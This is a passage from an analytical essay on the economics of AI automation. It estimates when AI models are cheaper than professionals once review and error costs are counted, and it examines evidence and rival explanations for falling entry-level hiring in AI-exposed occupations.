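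In the simplest case, an expert tries the model once and does the task by hand if the result isn't good enough. With GPT-5, this costs about $307. The expert can also keep asking until the model succeeds. The table gives the cost of a professional working alone divided by the cost with the model, so a figure below 1 means the model made the work more expensive.

| Model | Win rate | No review | Tried once, then fixed | Tried until it succeeds |
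|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 12.5% | 5,172 | 0.90 | 0.53 |
| o4-mini | 29.1% | 1,265 | 1.06 | 1.22 |
| o3 | 35.2% | 480 | 1.13 | 1.47 |
| GPT-5 | 39.0% | 474 | 1.18 | 1.63 |

GPT-4o was by far the cheapest model to run, but it was the only one that cost more than a person once the cost of reviewing its work was included. Win rates have roughly doubled since GPT-5. At the 74% win rate that the top model reached in 2026, trying the model once would cut the cost to about $180, half that of a professional, if reviews still cost $86 and the model cost very little to run.

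In some ways these estimates are too pessimistic. Many deliverables judged worse than a professional's were still usable, and a reviewer gets quicker and can improve the request after a bad first attempt. But the last column assumes that every attempt has the same chance of success. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) cites an analysis of METR's tests in which 83% of the sets of repeated runs contained only successes or only failures, compared with about 60% expected if the runs were independent. If a model has failed a task once, trying again may well be a waste of money.

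Patwardhan and colleagues acknowledge that they left out the cost of catastrophic mistakes. About 3% of GPT-5's losing deliverables were catastrophic, or 1.8% of all its deliverables. If reviewers missed a fifth of those and each missed mistake cost about $15,000, the losses would cancel out GPT-5's $54 saving per task. A wrong diagnosis could cost far more, and a rude reply to a customer much less.

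### People make mistakes too

The comparison so far assumes that the person makes no mistakes, which biases it against the model. When METR asked software maintainers to review human patches that their projects had already accepted, the maintainers approved only 68%. GDPval's cost estimates also leave out the chance that human work is faulty and the time managers spend reviewing it.

Let h be the chance that an analyst's report contains an unnoticed mistake that costs $5,000. The analyst then costs an average of 400 + 5,000h dollars per report. The model costs 481 + 1,200h dollars, which includes the 1,200h because a person redoes 24% of its reports and may make the same kind of mistake. The model is cheaper when h is above about 2.1%, even though it leaves about three times as many unnoticed mistakes as the analyst. A manager therefore has to know how many more mistakes the model makes than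 the people it would replace, and how many of each kind somebody catches.

Few firms know how often their own staff make errors. Human errors may be easier to catch, because a rushed report often looks rushed and a manager learns which analysts are careless. A person can also say which parts they weren't sure about. But people get tired, and managers may not check a trusted colleague's work at all.

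A model's mistakes are also more likely to repeat. If fifty analysts each misread a trade table now and then, they will probably make different mistakes, but one model may misread the same kind of table in every report. The average loss could be the same, but the worst year would be much worse with the model. Once somebody finds the fault, though, the firm can correct every affected report and change the instructions, which is easier than retraining fifty people.

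### How errors add up over linked steps

The chance of success also depends on how many steps a job has and whether one mistake spoils the rest. If an agent gets each of ten linked steps right 95% of the time, it completes the job 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 60% of the time. At 99% per step, it succeeds about 90% of the time. In the $400 example, with a fifth of failures unnoticed, the agent would cost $615 a job at 95% per step and $211 at 99%.

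Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed that agents fail at a constant rate for each minute that a task would take a person. If T is an agent's 50% time horizon, its chance of success on a task of length t is then

0.5^(t/T)

Doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success, so an agent with a 50% chance of completing Monday's work has a 25% chance of completing both Monday's and Tuesday's. An agent has a 99% chance of success on tasks about one seventieth as long as its 50% horizon, the task length at which it succeeds half the time. For an agent with a ten-hour horizon, that is about nine minutes.

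Ord found that this model fitted METR's early results about as well as METR's own curve. People's success fell more slowly as tasks got longer. They completed about half of the tasks that took an hour and a half and more than 20% of twelve-hour tasks, compared with the 6% expected at a constant failure rate. Ord suggested that people may be better at correcting their earlier mistakes, though the result could also come from combining people of different ability in one graph.

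In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, Ord now thinks that an agent's risk of failing at any given moment falls during a task. For the same 50% horizon, agents would then be less reliable on shorter tasks than his first model predicted. METR had already reported in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) that the horizon for 80% success was four to six times shorter than the one for 50%, whereas a constant failure rate would make it about three times shorter. With the rates of decline that Zhao quotes for leading models, the 99% horizon would be between about 110 and 1,200 times shorter than the 50% horizon. These figures are extrapolations, because METR had too little data to measure reliability that high.

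Zhao argues that such curves can't show whether the risk really falls during a task. If half of all tasks are easy, with a 99% chance of getting through each hour, and half are hard, with a 50% chance, then on average 74.5% of attempts survive the first hour, and 82.6% of those survive the second. The risk seems to fall only because half of the attempts at hard tasks fail in the first hour, which leaves easy tasks as about two thirds of the remaining attempts. An anonymous paper that Zhao discusses used repeated runs to correct for this and found that the risk rises during a task.

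In four experiments with two freely available models, Zhao also found that asking for twice as many steps made the models less accurate on the first steps, even though these were the same in both versions. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025), models made more mistakes when they could see their own earlier errors, although letting them reason before answering reduced this effect. Multiplying the success rates of separate steps can therefore overestimate the chance that a model will complete the whole task. A firm should test an agent on jobs as long as the ones it plans to hand over.

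Early mistakes also make failures harder to notice, because later steps that build on a wrong figure still agree with one another. *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?* (2026) reports that, as tasks get longer, agents tend to patch individual problems instead of rechecking their assumptions. A longer job can therefore raise u as well as lower p.

### When recovery and checks help

Multiplying the steps' success rates gives the right answer only if every mistake ruins the whole project. If the ten steps are ten separate charts, a mistake in one doesn't affect the others. An agent may also notice that a total looks wrong and go back to fix it. This may partly explain why longer projects on the Remote Labor Index were no harder than shorter ones.

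Checking each step can make an agent much more likely to finish a task. Suppose an agent gets each of ten steps right 95% of the time, a check catches 80% of its mistakes, and the agent retries each of those steps once. Each step then succeeds 98.8% of the time, and the chance of completing all ten rises from 60% to about 89%. But a similar model used as the checker may miss most of the same mistakes. If it catches only 20% of them, the chance rises only to 66%. Dividing the work into steps makes such checks possible, and *LEAD* (2026) found that models could reliably carry out long sequences of simple steps only when the task was broken into parts.

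More checks cost more, however. In the theory of AI chains by Demirer and colleagues, a firm may save money by giving AI a step that people do better, because this avoids a check in the middle. In their example, a person takes 25, 6 and 8 units of time to do three steps by hand. AI succeeds at the steps 95%, 30% and 90% of the time, and checking the last one takes 4 units. Assigning each step separately to whichever is cheaper costs 35.4 units. Giving AI all three and checking only the end costs

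4 / (0.95 × 0.3 × 0.9) ≈ 15.6

The chain works only about 26% of the time, so the worker has to check almost four attempts on average, but each check is quick.

This saving depends on the worker recognising every failure, so it is risky to keep retrying an unreliable model until its output looks right. If the worker missed just one failure in ten, more than a fifth of the results they accepted would be faulty, because the model fails so often and each failure is another chance to miss something.

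Demirer and colleagues also show why a small improvement in AI can have a large effect. A better model may change little until it is reliable enough to handle a longer chain of steps, and then the firm reorganises several steps at once. The order of the steps matters too. In another example, a firm uses AI for two of four steps if those two are next to each other, but for none if the two are separated by steps that AI does badly.

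### What happens to the work that people keep?

One group of theories begins with *The O-Ring Theory of Economic Development* (Kremer, 1993), which describes production where a mistake in any one of several tasks can ruin the result. The name refers to the failed seal that destroyed the space shuttle Challenger. In a passage quoted in *Artificial Intelligence and work* (2022), David Autor applied Kremer's idea to automation and argued that when machines make some steps cheaper or more reliable, the steps people still do become more valuable.

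Gans and Goldfarb (2026), in *O-Ring Automation*, add that a worker who hands over some tasks has more time for the rest. Imas, in *How Will AI-driven Automation Actually Affect Jobs?*, explains their model. A job's output is the quality of all its n tasks multiplied together, and quality is proportional to the time spent on each. If machines take over k tasks at a quality r times the worker's, output changes by a factor of

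r^k × (n/(n − k))^(n − k)

If an analyst hands two of five tasks to a model, the second part of this expression is about 4.6. Output rises even if the model's work is only half as good as the analyst's.

That result depends on quality growing without limit, which it rarely does in office work. Suppose instead that quality means the chance of getting a task right. The analyst gets each task right 95% of the time, and extra time raises this to 99%. The machine then has to be right more than 89% of the time on each of its two tasks, or the whole job will fail more often than before. The extra time still helps, but much less than the formula suggests.

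Gans and Goldfarb conclude that exposure scores overstate job loss when tasks depend on one another, and that a worker's income can rise when part of the job is automated. Imas points out that employment could still fall if customers don't buy much more.

Autor and Thompson (2025), in *Expertise*, expect a different result depending on which tasks go. If automation removes the easy part of a job, the people who remain need more expertise, so fewer qualify and pay rises. If it removes the expert part, more people can do the job and pay falls. They compared 303 American occupations between 1980 and 2018, estimating the expertise that tasks required from how rare and specialised the words describing them were. Two examples had opposite results:

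| Occupation | What computers mostly removed | Jobs, 1980 to 2018 | Average hourly pay after inflation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bookkeepers and accounting clerks | Simpler tasks, such as basic bookkeeping | 1.62 million to 1.11 million | $13.07 to $18.17 |
| Stock and inventory clerks | More expert tasks, such as flagging price problems | 0.54 million to 1.48 million | $14.30 to $12.43 |

The growth of online shopping and other changes may also have increased demand for stock clerks, but the pattern held across the wider set of occupations. As another example, Thompson told MIT Sloan that satellite navigation made taxi drivers' knowledge of the streets less valuable, so wages fell but many more people became drivers.

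Autor and Thompson assume that once a machine can do a task, nobody needs the expertise for it. That assumption fits satellite navigation better than a model that sometimes fails, because someone has to notice when the model gets a growth rate wrong, and that may take the same skill as calculating it. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) cites a 1983 warning about the "ironies of automation". People keep the hardest tasks and also have to monitor the machine, which they do badly, while they lose the practice they need to do either well.

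In *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026) expect checking to become the main limit on what firms can do. In their theory, the cost of automating tasks falls quickly, but the cost of verifying the results falls slowly because it depends on human time and experience. Work that anyone can measure becomes cheap, however much training it used to require, and higher pay goes to people who can check the work or accept responsibility for it. They also warn that automating junior work removes the practice that teaches people to check.

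Suppose a model drafts market analyses and a senior analyst reviews them. The O-ring theory implies that this makes the analyst more valuable by leaving more time for the recommendation. Autor and Thompson would agree if drafting was the easier part of the job. But they would expect the analyst's pay to fall if the model also made the recommendation well and the analyst only had to send it. Catalini and colleagues would expect drafting to lose its value even if it was the harder part. They would expect the analyst to earn more only by being able to tell whether the report is right.

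Catalini and colleagues' theory applies best to an unreliable model, but they probably exaggerate how fixed the cost of checking is. Software can already look up whether a court case exists, and a better agent may compare every figure with its source. Checking will probably stay expensive for questions of judgement, such as whether to enter a market.

### Where will models replace people first?

The $400 example can also be used to predict where automation comes early. Without a check, every failure costs L, so the expected cost is 5 + 0.3L. With the check it is 181 + 0.06L. If we treat the person's work as faultless again, the cheapest choice depends on the loss:

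| Loss from an unnoticed failure | Cheapest choice |
|---|---|
| Below about $730 | Use the model without a check |
| About $730 to $3,650 | Use the model and check its work |
| Above about $3,650 | Employ a person |

Automation should therefore come early where mistakes do little harm, as in a first draft of an internal memo, and where users see mistakes at once. If someone can judge an image in seconds and ask for another, a 30% failure rate raises the cost of a good image from $5 to about $5 / 0.7 = $7. Catalini and colleagues use this to explain why chat, images and short pieces of code were the first popular uses of AI. Their explanation is plausible, although early models were also relatively good at these tasks.

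Imas adds that firms have more reason to automate jobs with few tasks. Paying $10 million to automate one task is more attractive if it is the worker's only remaining task than if the worker has nineteen others. A commenter on his article concluded that people in complex jobs might become steadily more valuable until AI could do all but one of their tasks, and then lose their jobs suddenly.

Automation should be slowest where a firm is liable for expensive mistakes that take a long time to appear. Liability matters because the firm that saves money by using a model may not bear the losses when the model fails. If the consultancy had to pay only $1,000 of each $5,000 loss, the model would cost it $241 a job, so the consultancy would replace the analyst. Its clients would bear the other $4,000 of each loss, and the total cost would still be $481 a job. Catalini and colleagues call for liability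 rules that make firms bear such losses. With full liability, the consultancy would keep the analyst until the model or the checks improved.

Liability can also slow automation too much. If clients forgive an analyst's mistake but sue over the same mistake by a model, a firm may keep employing people even where the model errs less often.

Catalini and colleagues expect companies to start selling insured results. Insurance would turn a rare, large loss into a regular bill, which would still have to cover the expected loss of 0.06 × 5,000 = $300 a job in this example. A manager who thought the check caught everything would then see the cost before automating. But to set the price, an insurer would need to know how many failures go unnoticed, and those are the hardest to count.

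A professional who is liable for a document can still use AI to prepare it, as many lawyers do. Liability is therefore more likely to protect the job of the person who signs the document than the jobs of those who used to draft it. *Endogenous Task Bundling, Skills and Automation* (Gans, 2026) describes a similar effect in theory, where rules that keep a job's tasks together can save a senior post while the junior role that did the automated task disappears.

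## What has happened to employment and hiring so far?

AI has not caused a visible fall in total employment. But American firms now employ fewer people in their early twenties in occupations exposed to AI, such as software development and customer service, mainly because they hire fewer of them. Economists disagree about how much of this decline is due to AI.

### Young workers in exposed occupations

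The best-known evidence comes from ADP, which runs payrolls for American employers. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) followed a fixed set of firms from January 2021 to June 2026, with 3.5 to 5 million full-time employees in any month. They sorted occupations into five groups by exposure, using the scores of Eloundou and colleagues, and compared employment with its level in November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT.

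Total employment at these firms grew by about 6%, and employment in the most exposed group grew by about 4%. Among workers aged 22 to 25, however, employment fell by about 11% in the two most exposed groups and grew by about 10% in the other three. To calculate the shortfall, the researchers asked how much higher employment in the exposed jobs would be if it had kept pace with the rest:

1 − (1 − 0.11)/(1 + 0.10) = 1 − 0.89/1.10 ≈ 19%

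Experienced workers in the same occupations had no comparable shortfall. Employment of people aged 35 to 49 in the two most exposed groups grew by about 10%.

The 19% shortfall is in young people's employment in exposed jobs relative to other jobs, so it isn't the share who are out of work. Suppose 100 young people work in exposed jobs and 100 in other jobs, and ten switch from exposed jobs to the others. The shortfall is then 1 − 90/110, or 18%, although everyone still has a job. In the ADP data, growth in less exposed jobs made up for most of the loss in exposed jobs, and total employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell by 1.9%. Employment grew in every older age group over the same period, so young people did fall behind, but by much less than 19%.

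A large change for one group can have little effect on total employment. Workers aged 22 to 25 make up less than a tenth of the sample, and about 57% of them were in the two most exposed groups in 2022. The gap of 21 percentage points therefore amounts to at most 0.10 × 0.57 × 0.21, or 1.2% of all jobs at these firms.

The shortfall has grown from 15% in July 2025 to 19%. The November 2025 version of *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* reported a different, widely known figure, a 16% relative decline. It compared exposed and less exposed young workers within the same firm, so that the effects of a bad year for the firm would cancel out. This comparison is no longer the paper's main result. Its estimates still point to a decline, but they vary with the sample and changed noticeably when the researchers improved their data processing. The claim that trouble at particular firms can't explain the decline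 is therefore weaker than it seemed in 2025.

### Fewer hires, not more layoffs

At the ADP firms, young workers in both exposed and other jobs became less likely to leave or lose their jobs after 2022. But hiring fell more for exposed jobs.

Government records that link workers to their employers show a similar pattern. Tucker (2026), in the US Census Bureau working paper *You're (not) Hired*, used them to track employment by industry and state. In the most exposed fifth of these industry-state combinations, employment of 22- to 24-year-olds fell by 12% in the ten quarters after ChatGPT's release, but it stayed stable in less exposed industries. The hiring rate had largely recovered by early 2025, but only because firms had fewer young employees. For example, a firm that cuts its young staff from 100 to 88 and its yearly hires from 50 to 44 still has a hiring rate of 50%.

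Pay has changed much less than employment. Base salary trends in the ADP data differ little by age or exposure, though the data leave out bonuses and shares, which matter most in well-paid exposed jobs. Tucker found that young workers' earnings grew slightly more slowly in the most exposed industries. Employers rarely cut salaries, so weaker demand for junior analysts may first show up as unfilled posts.

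The declines also depend on how people use AI. Brynjolfsson and colleagues used records of conversations with Claude to separate uses that automate a task from uses that assist the person doing it, then compared occupations by how common each kind of use was. Where automating use was higher by one standard deviation (a measure of how widely occupations differ), employment of 22- to 25-year-olds grew by about ten percentage points less. The relationship weakened steadily with age and almost disappeared for workers over 50. Assisting use had no reliable relationship with young people's employment, but where it was one standard deviation higher, employment of people aged 41 to 49 grew by 2.4 points more.

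This contrast is some of the better evidence that AI is involved, since there is no reason to expect a general slump to track how people use Claude. But occupations where people hand whole tasks to a chatbot may differ from the rest in other ways, such as how standardised the work is or how easily a firm can move it abroad.

### What happened at firms that adopted AI?

Exposure is only an estimate of what AI could do, so some researchers compare firms that use AI with firms that don't, and their results conflict.

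In *Generative AI as Seniority-Biased Technological Change*, Hosseini and Lichtinger (2025) used LinkedIn profiles and job advertisements covering about 65 million workers at more than 280,000 American firms. They counted a firm as an adopter if it had advertised for someone to build generative AI into its work. By March 2025, 10,433 firms (3.7%) were adopters, and they accounted for about 16% of the jobs.

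Junior employment followed the same trend at adopters and other firms from 2015 to 2022. It then began to fall at adopters, and after six quarters it was about 9% lower relative to other firms. Senior employment showed no such change in trend. The decline in junior employment came mainly from slower hiring, and junior staff at adopters became less likely to leave. In a May 2026 update, Hosseini and Lichtinger also matched job advertisements to lists of tasks. Exposed tasks had become less common in adopters' advertisements for junior posts but not for senior posts, and juniors had not taken over senior work in exchange.

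According to Fortune (2026), the consultancy PwC analyzed more than a billion job postings and found that AI was making entry-level jobs harder for entry-level workers to get, because employers now asked for more. Job postings don't show whom employers end up hiring, though.

*Still Waters, Rapid Currents* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2026) found that chatbots had almost no effect on workers' earnings or hours in Denmark. The study surveyed 25,000 workers at 7,000 workplaces in 11 highly exposed occupations and linked their answers to official records of pay and hours up to December 2024. It compared chatbot users with similar workers who didn't use them and ruled out average effects on earnings or hours of more than 2%. It also found no significant effect in any of the 11 occupations or among daily users.

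Young people's employment in exposed occupations also fell in Denmark, but it fell no more at workplaces that encouraged chatbot use. This is evidence against the idea that firms stop hiring juniors after adopting AI. Workers mostly used the time they saved for other tasks, and some took on new ones, such as reviewing AI output. Chatbot users were also more likely to have changed occupation, and those who switched had faster earnings growth, but there were too few of them to change the average.

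Part of the disagreement may come from what counts as adoption. A Danish employer that encourages staff to use a chatbot may have done much less than an American one that hires a specialist to build AI into its work. Even where employers did nothing to promote chatbots, about 40% of the Danish workers had used them at work, so workplaces that encouraged chatbots differed less from those that didn't. On the other hand, firms that advertise for AI specialists are larger than average and may have been planning to hire fewer juniors anyway. Hosseini and Lichtinger found no sign of such a change before adoption, but can't rule it out.

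Neither comparison captures effects that spread from one firm to another. If the coffee-machine company uses an agent for its market analysis and stops paying a consultancy, the consultancy may hire one fewer analyst without using any AI. That lost job would then appear in the figures for firms that didn't adopt AI, so the study would underestimate the harm.

Even if AI caused the whole decline in junior employment at American adopters, it would explain only a small part of the change nationally. If adopters employed 16% of all juniors, a 9% decline at those firms would lower total junior employment by about 1.4%, or less if some of those juniors found jobs elsewhere. The true effect could be larger, because many firms use AI without advertising for a specialist and so aren't counted as adopters.

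*What is really happening to jobs?*, a 2026 review from the Stanford Institute for Economic Policy Research, cites a study in which firms that bought AI tools expanded employment by 10% over two years. This could mean that AI helps firms grow, or that growing firms buy more software.

### Unemployment and missing jobs in 2026

Unemployment figures show little sign of mass job loss from AI. According to SIEPR, the unemployment rate has risen since 2022 by 0.77 percentage points for the fifth of American workers most exposed to AI and by 0.85 points for the least exposed fifth. An early analysis by Brookings and the Budget Lab at Yale found that the mix of occupations had stayed broadly stable for 33 months after ChatGPT's release. In October 2026, the Budget Lab still found no clear link between AI use and employment, according to EconoTimes' *Economists Test AI as Effects on Research Jobs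 Remain Unclear* (2026).

SIEPR puts recent graduates' unemployment rate at 5.6% in early 2026, up 1.6 points in three years. But Fairlie and Wu (2026), in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, found no further jump last summer, when the first graduates since AI became common at work were looking for jobs. They compared June through August with the same months of the previous four years, because graduate unemployment always rises in summer. Recent graduates' unemployment also hadn't risen significantly relative to that of older graduates or young people without degrees. Including graduates who wanted a job but weren't searching raised the rate by nearly two points, but still showed no significant increase.

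These results are consistent with the payroll data. A graduate who would once have become a market analyst and now works in a shop still counts as employed. Fairlie and Wu used a household survey that includes relatively few recent graduates, so it could also miss a moderate increase in unemployment.

The Burning Glass Institute and RAISE US estimate that the United States has 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than earlier growth would predict. *1m+ missing jobs* (Irwin and Brown, 2026) reports that white-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy has added 4.4 million jobs. Here too, the researchers think the missing workers were never hired.

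The fall of 700,000 is a count, but the 1.5 million gap depends on a forecast. The researchers extended the 2005–2019 trend to get 33.4 million jobs, compared with the actual 31.9 million. If factors unrelated to AI slowed white-collar job growth by a quarter of a percentage point a year after 2019, the forecast should be about 600,000 jobs lower, which would remove more than a third of the gap. The researchers say that interest rates and the end of pandemic hiring may have contributed.

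Workers' accounts suggest that few have lost jobs to AI. SmarterArticles' *AI and the Jobs Never Posted* (2026) reports that in a YouGov survey of 1,250 American workers in summer 2026, about 3% said they had lost a job because of AI since 2023. About 9% said they had received a promotion or other advancement related to AI, and about 6% said they had found a kind of job that didn't exist before.

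Three per cent of the survey sample is about 38 people, so the true share could easily be 2% or 4%. People may not know why an employer dismissed or promoted them. Applicants know even less about jobs that a firm decided not to advertise, so a survey about lost jobs is a poor way to measure a decline in hiring.

### What else could have caused the decline?

ChatGPT was released in November 2022, during several other changes. The US Federal Reserve had begun raising interest rates that March. Technology companies had hired heavily during the pandemic and then cut back. Many office jobs had become remote, which makes it harder to train beginners and easier to move work to another country.

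Frank, Javadian Sabet and colleagues (2026), in *AI-exposed jobs deteriorated before ChatGPT*, argue that conditions in these jobs began to worsen too early for AI to be the main cause. They used US unemployment insurance claims to estimate the risk of unemployment in 22 broad occupation groups. People in exposed groups such as computing normally have a much lower risk than those in groups such as construction. This advantage shrank quickly from early 2022, and the risk in exposed groups levelled off after ChatGPT's release.

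The change closely followed interest rates. When Frank and colleagues left interest rates out of their statistical model, exposure to AI seemed to have a large effect after November 2022. When they allowed interest rates to affect exposed occupations differently, that effect almost vanished. In a separate analysis of more than 10 million LinkedIn profiles, graduates from 2021 onward entered exposed jobs at lower rates than earlier graduates, and the gap began before ChatGPT was released. SIEPR cites similar timing in a paper by Iscenko and Curto Millet (Economic Innovation Group, January 2026).

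Brynjolfsson and colleagues replied in *Canaries, Interest Rates, and Timing* (2026) that interest rates affect employment overall but poorly explain the especially sharp fall in entry-level hiring. Young people's employment grew 17.9 percentage points less in the most exposed occupations than in the least exposed ones, and 17.8 points less after adjusting for each occupation's sensitivity to interest rates. But their sensitivity measure, which other researchers had estimated from pre-2020 data, mostly reflects industries that produce goods, so the adjustment may be too small for office work. Tucker, using another method, attributes up to a quarter of the relative decline to interest rates.

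The two sides partly measure different things. A graduate who has never had a job usually can't claim unemployment insurance, so claims could stay level even if firms stopped hiring graduates. The LinkedIn results are harder to dismiss, because they concern first jobs and show that problems had begun before ChatGPT.

The pandemic boom can explain part of the decline but not all of it. In the ADP data, young people's employment in the most exposed occupations rose about 13 points relative to the least exposed between 2018–2019 and mid-2020. It was back at its starting level by late 2022, then fell another 17 points over more than three years. Excluding technology firms or computer occupations changes the result little. According to the Economic Policy Institute's *Class of 2026*, only about a tenth of young college graduates work in technology, and a low rate of hiring across the economy is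 a major cause of their difficulties. When firms do little hiring or firing, people looking for a first job suffer most.

Offshoring and remote work are also incomplete explanations. Young people's employment has grown more slowly in exposed jobs even among those that workers can't do from home, such as bank teller and receptionist. Brynjolfsson and colleagues also found that most of the gap remained after they adjusted for remote work. But another team, using LinkedIn data, found that the same kind of adjustment removed much of the apparent effect of AI. Fairlie and Wu found some evidence that graduate unemployment in 2026 was higher where remote work was more available.

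Adjusting for education makes the largest difference. When Brynjolfsson and colleagues accounted for the share of college graduates in each occupation, the 18-point gap shrank to about 9, which is barely distinguishable from zero. The payroll data can't show which figure is the better estimate. The smaller one is better if something else has hurt graduates since 2022, such as poorer learning during the pandemic. But if AI is replacing the kind of knowledge that people learn at college, adjusting for education removes part of AI's effect, and the larger figure is better.

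The gap is also smaller in a more representative sample. Between 2022 and 2024, it was 13 points in the ADP data but only 2 points in a large government survey. Both sources showed similar gaps, of more than 20 points, in professional, information and financial services. The results differed mostly in education, health care and public administration, where the survey showed young people's employment growing faster in exposed jobs. Changes in how the Census Bureau weighted the survey explain part of the difference. The 19% shortfall may therefore be a fair estimate for office work in business, but it is probably too high for the whole economy.

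The decline in entry-level employment may have had different causes before and after 2024. SIEPR notes that after Brynjolfsson and colleagues added further controls, the decline wasn't notable until 2024. Models were weak in 2022, and on GDPval's tasks even GPT-4o, from 2024, cost more than it saved once an expert had reviewed its work. Interest rates and the end of the pandemic boom are therefore more likely than AI's actual abilities to explain the earlier decline. Hosseini and Lichtinger suggest that firms may also have cut hiring because they expected AI to improve, but the study couldn't test this. AI is a more plausible cause of the further decline since 2024, when models became much better and interest rates were no longer rising, but nobody has a reliable estimate of how much of it AI caused.

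The table compares what the main methods can establish.

| Evidence | What it helps to rule out | What it can't rule out |
|---|---|---|
| Payrolls, by age and occupation (Brynjolfsson and colleagues) | A slump that affects all young workers, or all workers in exposed jobs, equally | Other changes that affect young people in exposed jobs, such as poorer education |
| Government records, by industry and state (Tucker) | A decline that exists only among ADP's customers | Other differences between industries; the records don't show occupations |
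| Profiles and advertisements, by firm (Hosseini and Lichtinger) | Shocks that affect juniors and seniors at a firm equally | Other reasons why adopting firms want fewer juniors |
| Danish survey and official records (Humlum and Vestergaard) | Average effects above 2% on users' earnings and hours by the end of 2024 | Effects on people who don't use AI, and effects of newer models |
| Unemployment claims (Frank and colleagues) | ChatGPT's release as the start of the rise in unemployment risk | A later effect on people who never get a first job |
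| Household survey (Fairlie and Wu) | A very large jump in graduate unemployment in summer 2026 | Graduates taking worse jobs, or a smaller rise |

### Are losses greatest where work is easy to check?

If firms weighed costs as in the $400 example, they would replace people first where mistakes do little harm or where someone notices them quickly. Some of the evidence fits this pattern. Software developers and customer service representatives are two of the occupations in which young people's employment has fallen most clearly. Tests catch some faulty code within seconds, and a customer who gets a useless answer can complain at once.

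The same reasoning can explain why juniors have lost more than seniors. A manager usually reads a junior analyst's report before it goes to the client, so giving the draft to a model may not require an extra check. In the earlier example, the model's report cost $481, including an $80 check and the losses from mistakes that the check missed. The analyst's report cost $400 with no check. If the firm pays for the same check either way, the analyst's report costs $480, only $1 less than the model's. A senior analyst who makes the final recommendation may have nobody above them to catch a mistake, so replacing them would require a new check.

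Brynjolfsson and colleagues similarly suggest that AI may be automating the "checkable, process-intensive tasks" for which firms used to hire beginners. Their evidence concerns codified knowledge, which people learn from textbooks and written procedures rather than through experience. Young people's employment grew more slowly in occupations that depend on codified knowledge, but this relationship was no longer significant once the researchers accounted for education. They didn't measure how easy tasks are to check, and work that relies on codified knowledge isn't always easy to check. Tax law is written down, for example, but a client may not discover a mistake in tax advice for years.

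Other evidence doesn't fit so well. The Danish study found no significant effect on earnings or hours in customer support, where many mistakes do little harm, or in law or accounting, where they can do serious harm. That may be because the data end in 2024. SIEPR also reports that job postings for software developers grew faster than those for other occupations in the year to mid-2026, although code is easier to test than most office work. Firms may have ordered more programming because it became cheaper. Postings are also volatile. In Revelio Labs' *AI Labor Market Tracker* (2026), a monthly report from a workforce data company, the gap between the most and least exposed occupations narrowed from 40% in July to 29% in September.

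The data are too coarse to settle the question. Payroll records list a worker's occupation, but not the worker's tasks, who checks the results, or how much harm a missed mistake would do. One customer service representative might reset passwords while another tells people whether their insurance covers an operation, and both would be counted as having the same job. Tucker's records don't even separate a company's programmers from its receptionists.

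Exposure scores don't help, because they leave out the work of checking the output. Records of people using models to automate tasks are more useful, since people may hand over a whole task when they can easily judge the result. But they may also do so when they don't intend to check it.

A better test would compare occupations that have similar exposure but differ in how long typical work takes to check and how much damage an unnoticed mistake would do. Researchers could ask experienced workers to estimate both. If reliability matters to employers, junior hiring should have fallen more where checks are quick and mistakes do little damage. If it has fallen just as much in market analysis, where a wrong growth rate can go unnoticed for a year, then employers are either underestimating the risk or cutting jobs for other reasons.

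## Do employers respond to what AI does or to what it seems able to do?

Many employers have slowed hiring because of what they expect AI to do. Bacudo (2026), in *Expected AI gains prompt hiring freezes before returns are proven*, describes a survey of 1,006 senior executives in 11 countries. Almost 60% of their organisations had reduced or frozen hiring because they expected productivity gains, but only 2% had made large staff cuts tied to AI already in use. The comparison is a little unfair, because slowing hiring is a much smaller step than making large cuts. Still, if executives misjudge AI, people can lose job opportunities even when AI isn't yet doing any of the work.

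### Expected and actual job cuts

In 2025, 32% of respondents to McKinsey's global survey expected AI to reduce their organisation's headcount within a year. In 2026, only 14% of respondents reported a reduction, according to McKinsey's *AI job losses fall short of forecasts*, and about two thirds had seen little or no change. Even so, 39% expected AI to reduce headcount over the following year.

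Financial executives at large firms also expected AI to cut more jobs than it had so far. Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues (2026) surveyed 734 US financial executives around the end of 2025 for *Artificial Intelligence, Productivity, and the Workforce*. Large firms reported that AI had reduced their employment by an average of 0.01% in 2025, but they expected a reduction of 0.7% in 2026. Small firms expected a slight increase. Weighted to represent the whole economy, these forecasts imply about 502,000 fewer jobs in 2026, or less than 0.4% of the total, with a margin of error from about 262,000 to 741,000.

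The finance chiefs thought AI had raised output per worker by 1.7% to 2.1% in 2025, but their answers about revenue and staff implied a gain of only about 0.6%. Baslandze and colleagues suggest that some of the benefits had not yet increased revenue. Executives may also overestimate AI's benefits, as the programmers in METR's first trial did.

*Firm Data on AI*, a survey of nearly 6,000 executives in four countries, had similar results. More than 90% reported no effect on employment (People Matters, *90% of firms see no measurable AI impact on productivity or jobs*). On average, the executives expected AI to reduce their firms' headcount by 0.7% (SmarterArticles, *Mass AI Job Losses Have Not Arrived*, 2026).

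Two surveys of chief executives could both be right even though they seem to conflict. In a Mercer survey described in Tom's Hardware's *Executives are cutting jobs for an AI future that hasn't fully arrived*, 99% expected AI and automation to cause at least some job cuts within two years. In a KPMG survey, only 9% planned to reduce their workforce in 2026 because of AI, and 55% expected AI to increase hiring, according to Axios' *More CEOs envision hiring than firing due to AI, CEO survey finds* (2026). For example, a company that plans to lose three clerks and hire five engineers expects both some job cuts and a larger workforce.

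Cutting staff early doesn't seem to make AI more profitable. *AI isn't paying off in the way companies think* (Angelo, 2026) describes a Gartner survey in which 80% of companies reported workforce reductions, but the reductions did not correlate with higher returns. Firms already in trouble may have been quicker to cut, which could hide a benefit. Researchers writing in Fortune (2026) suggest that cuts can also do damage, because they make the remaining employees more hostile to AI, and employees' attitudes are among the best predictors of whether a firm becomes more productive with it.

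### Is AI the real reason?

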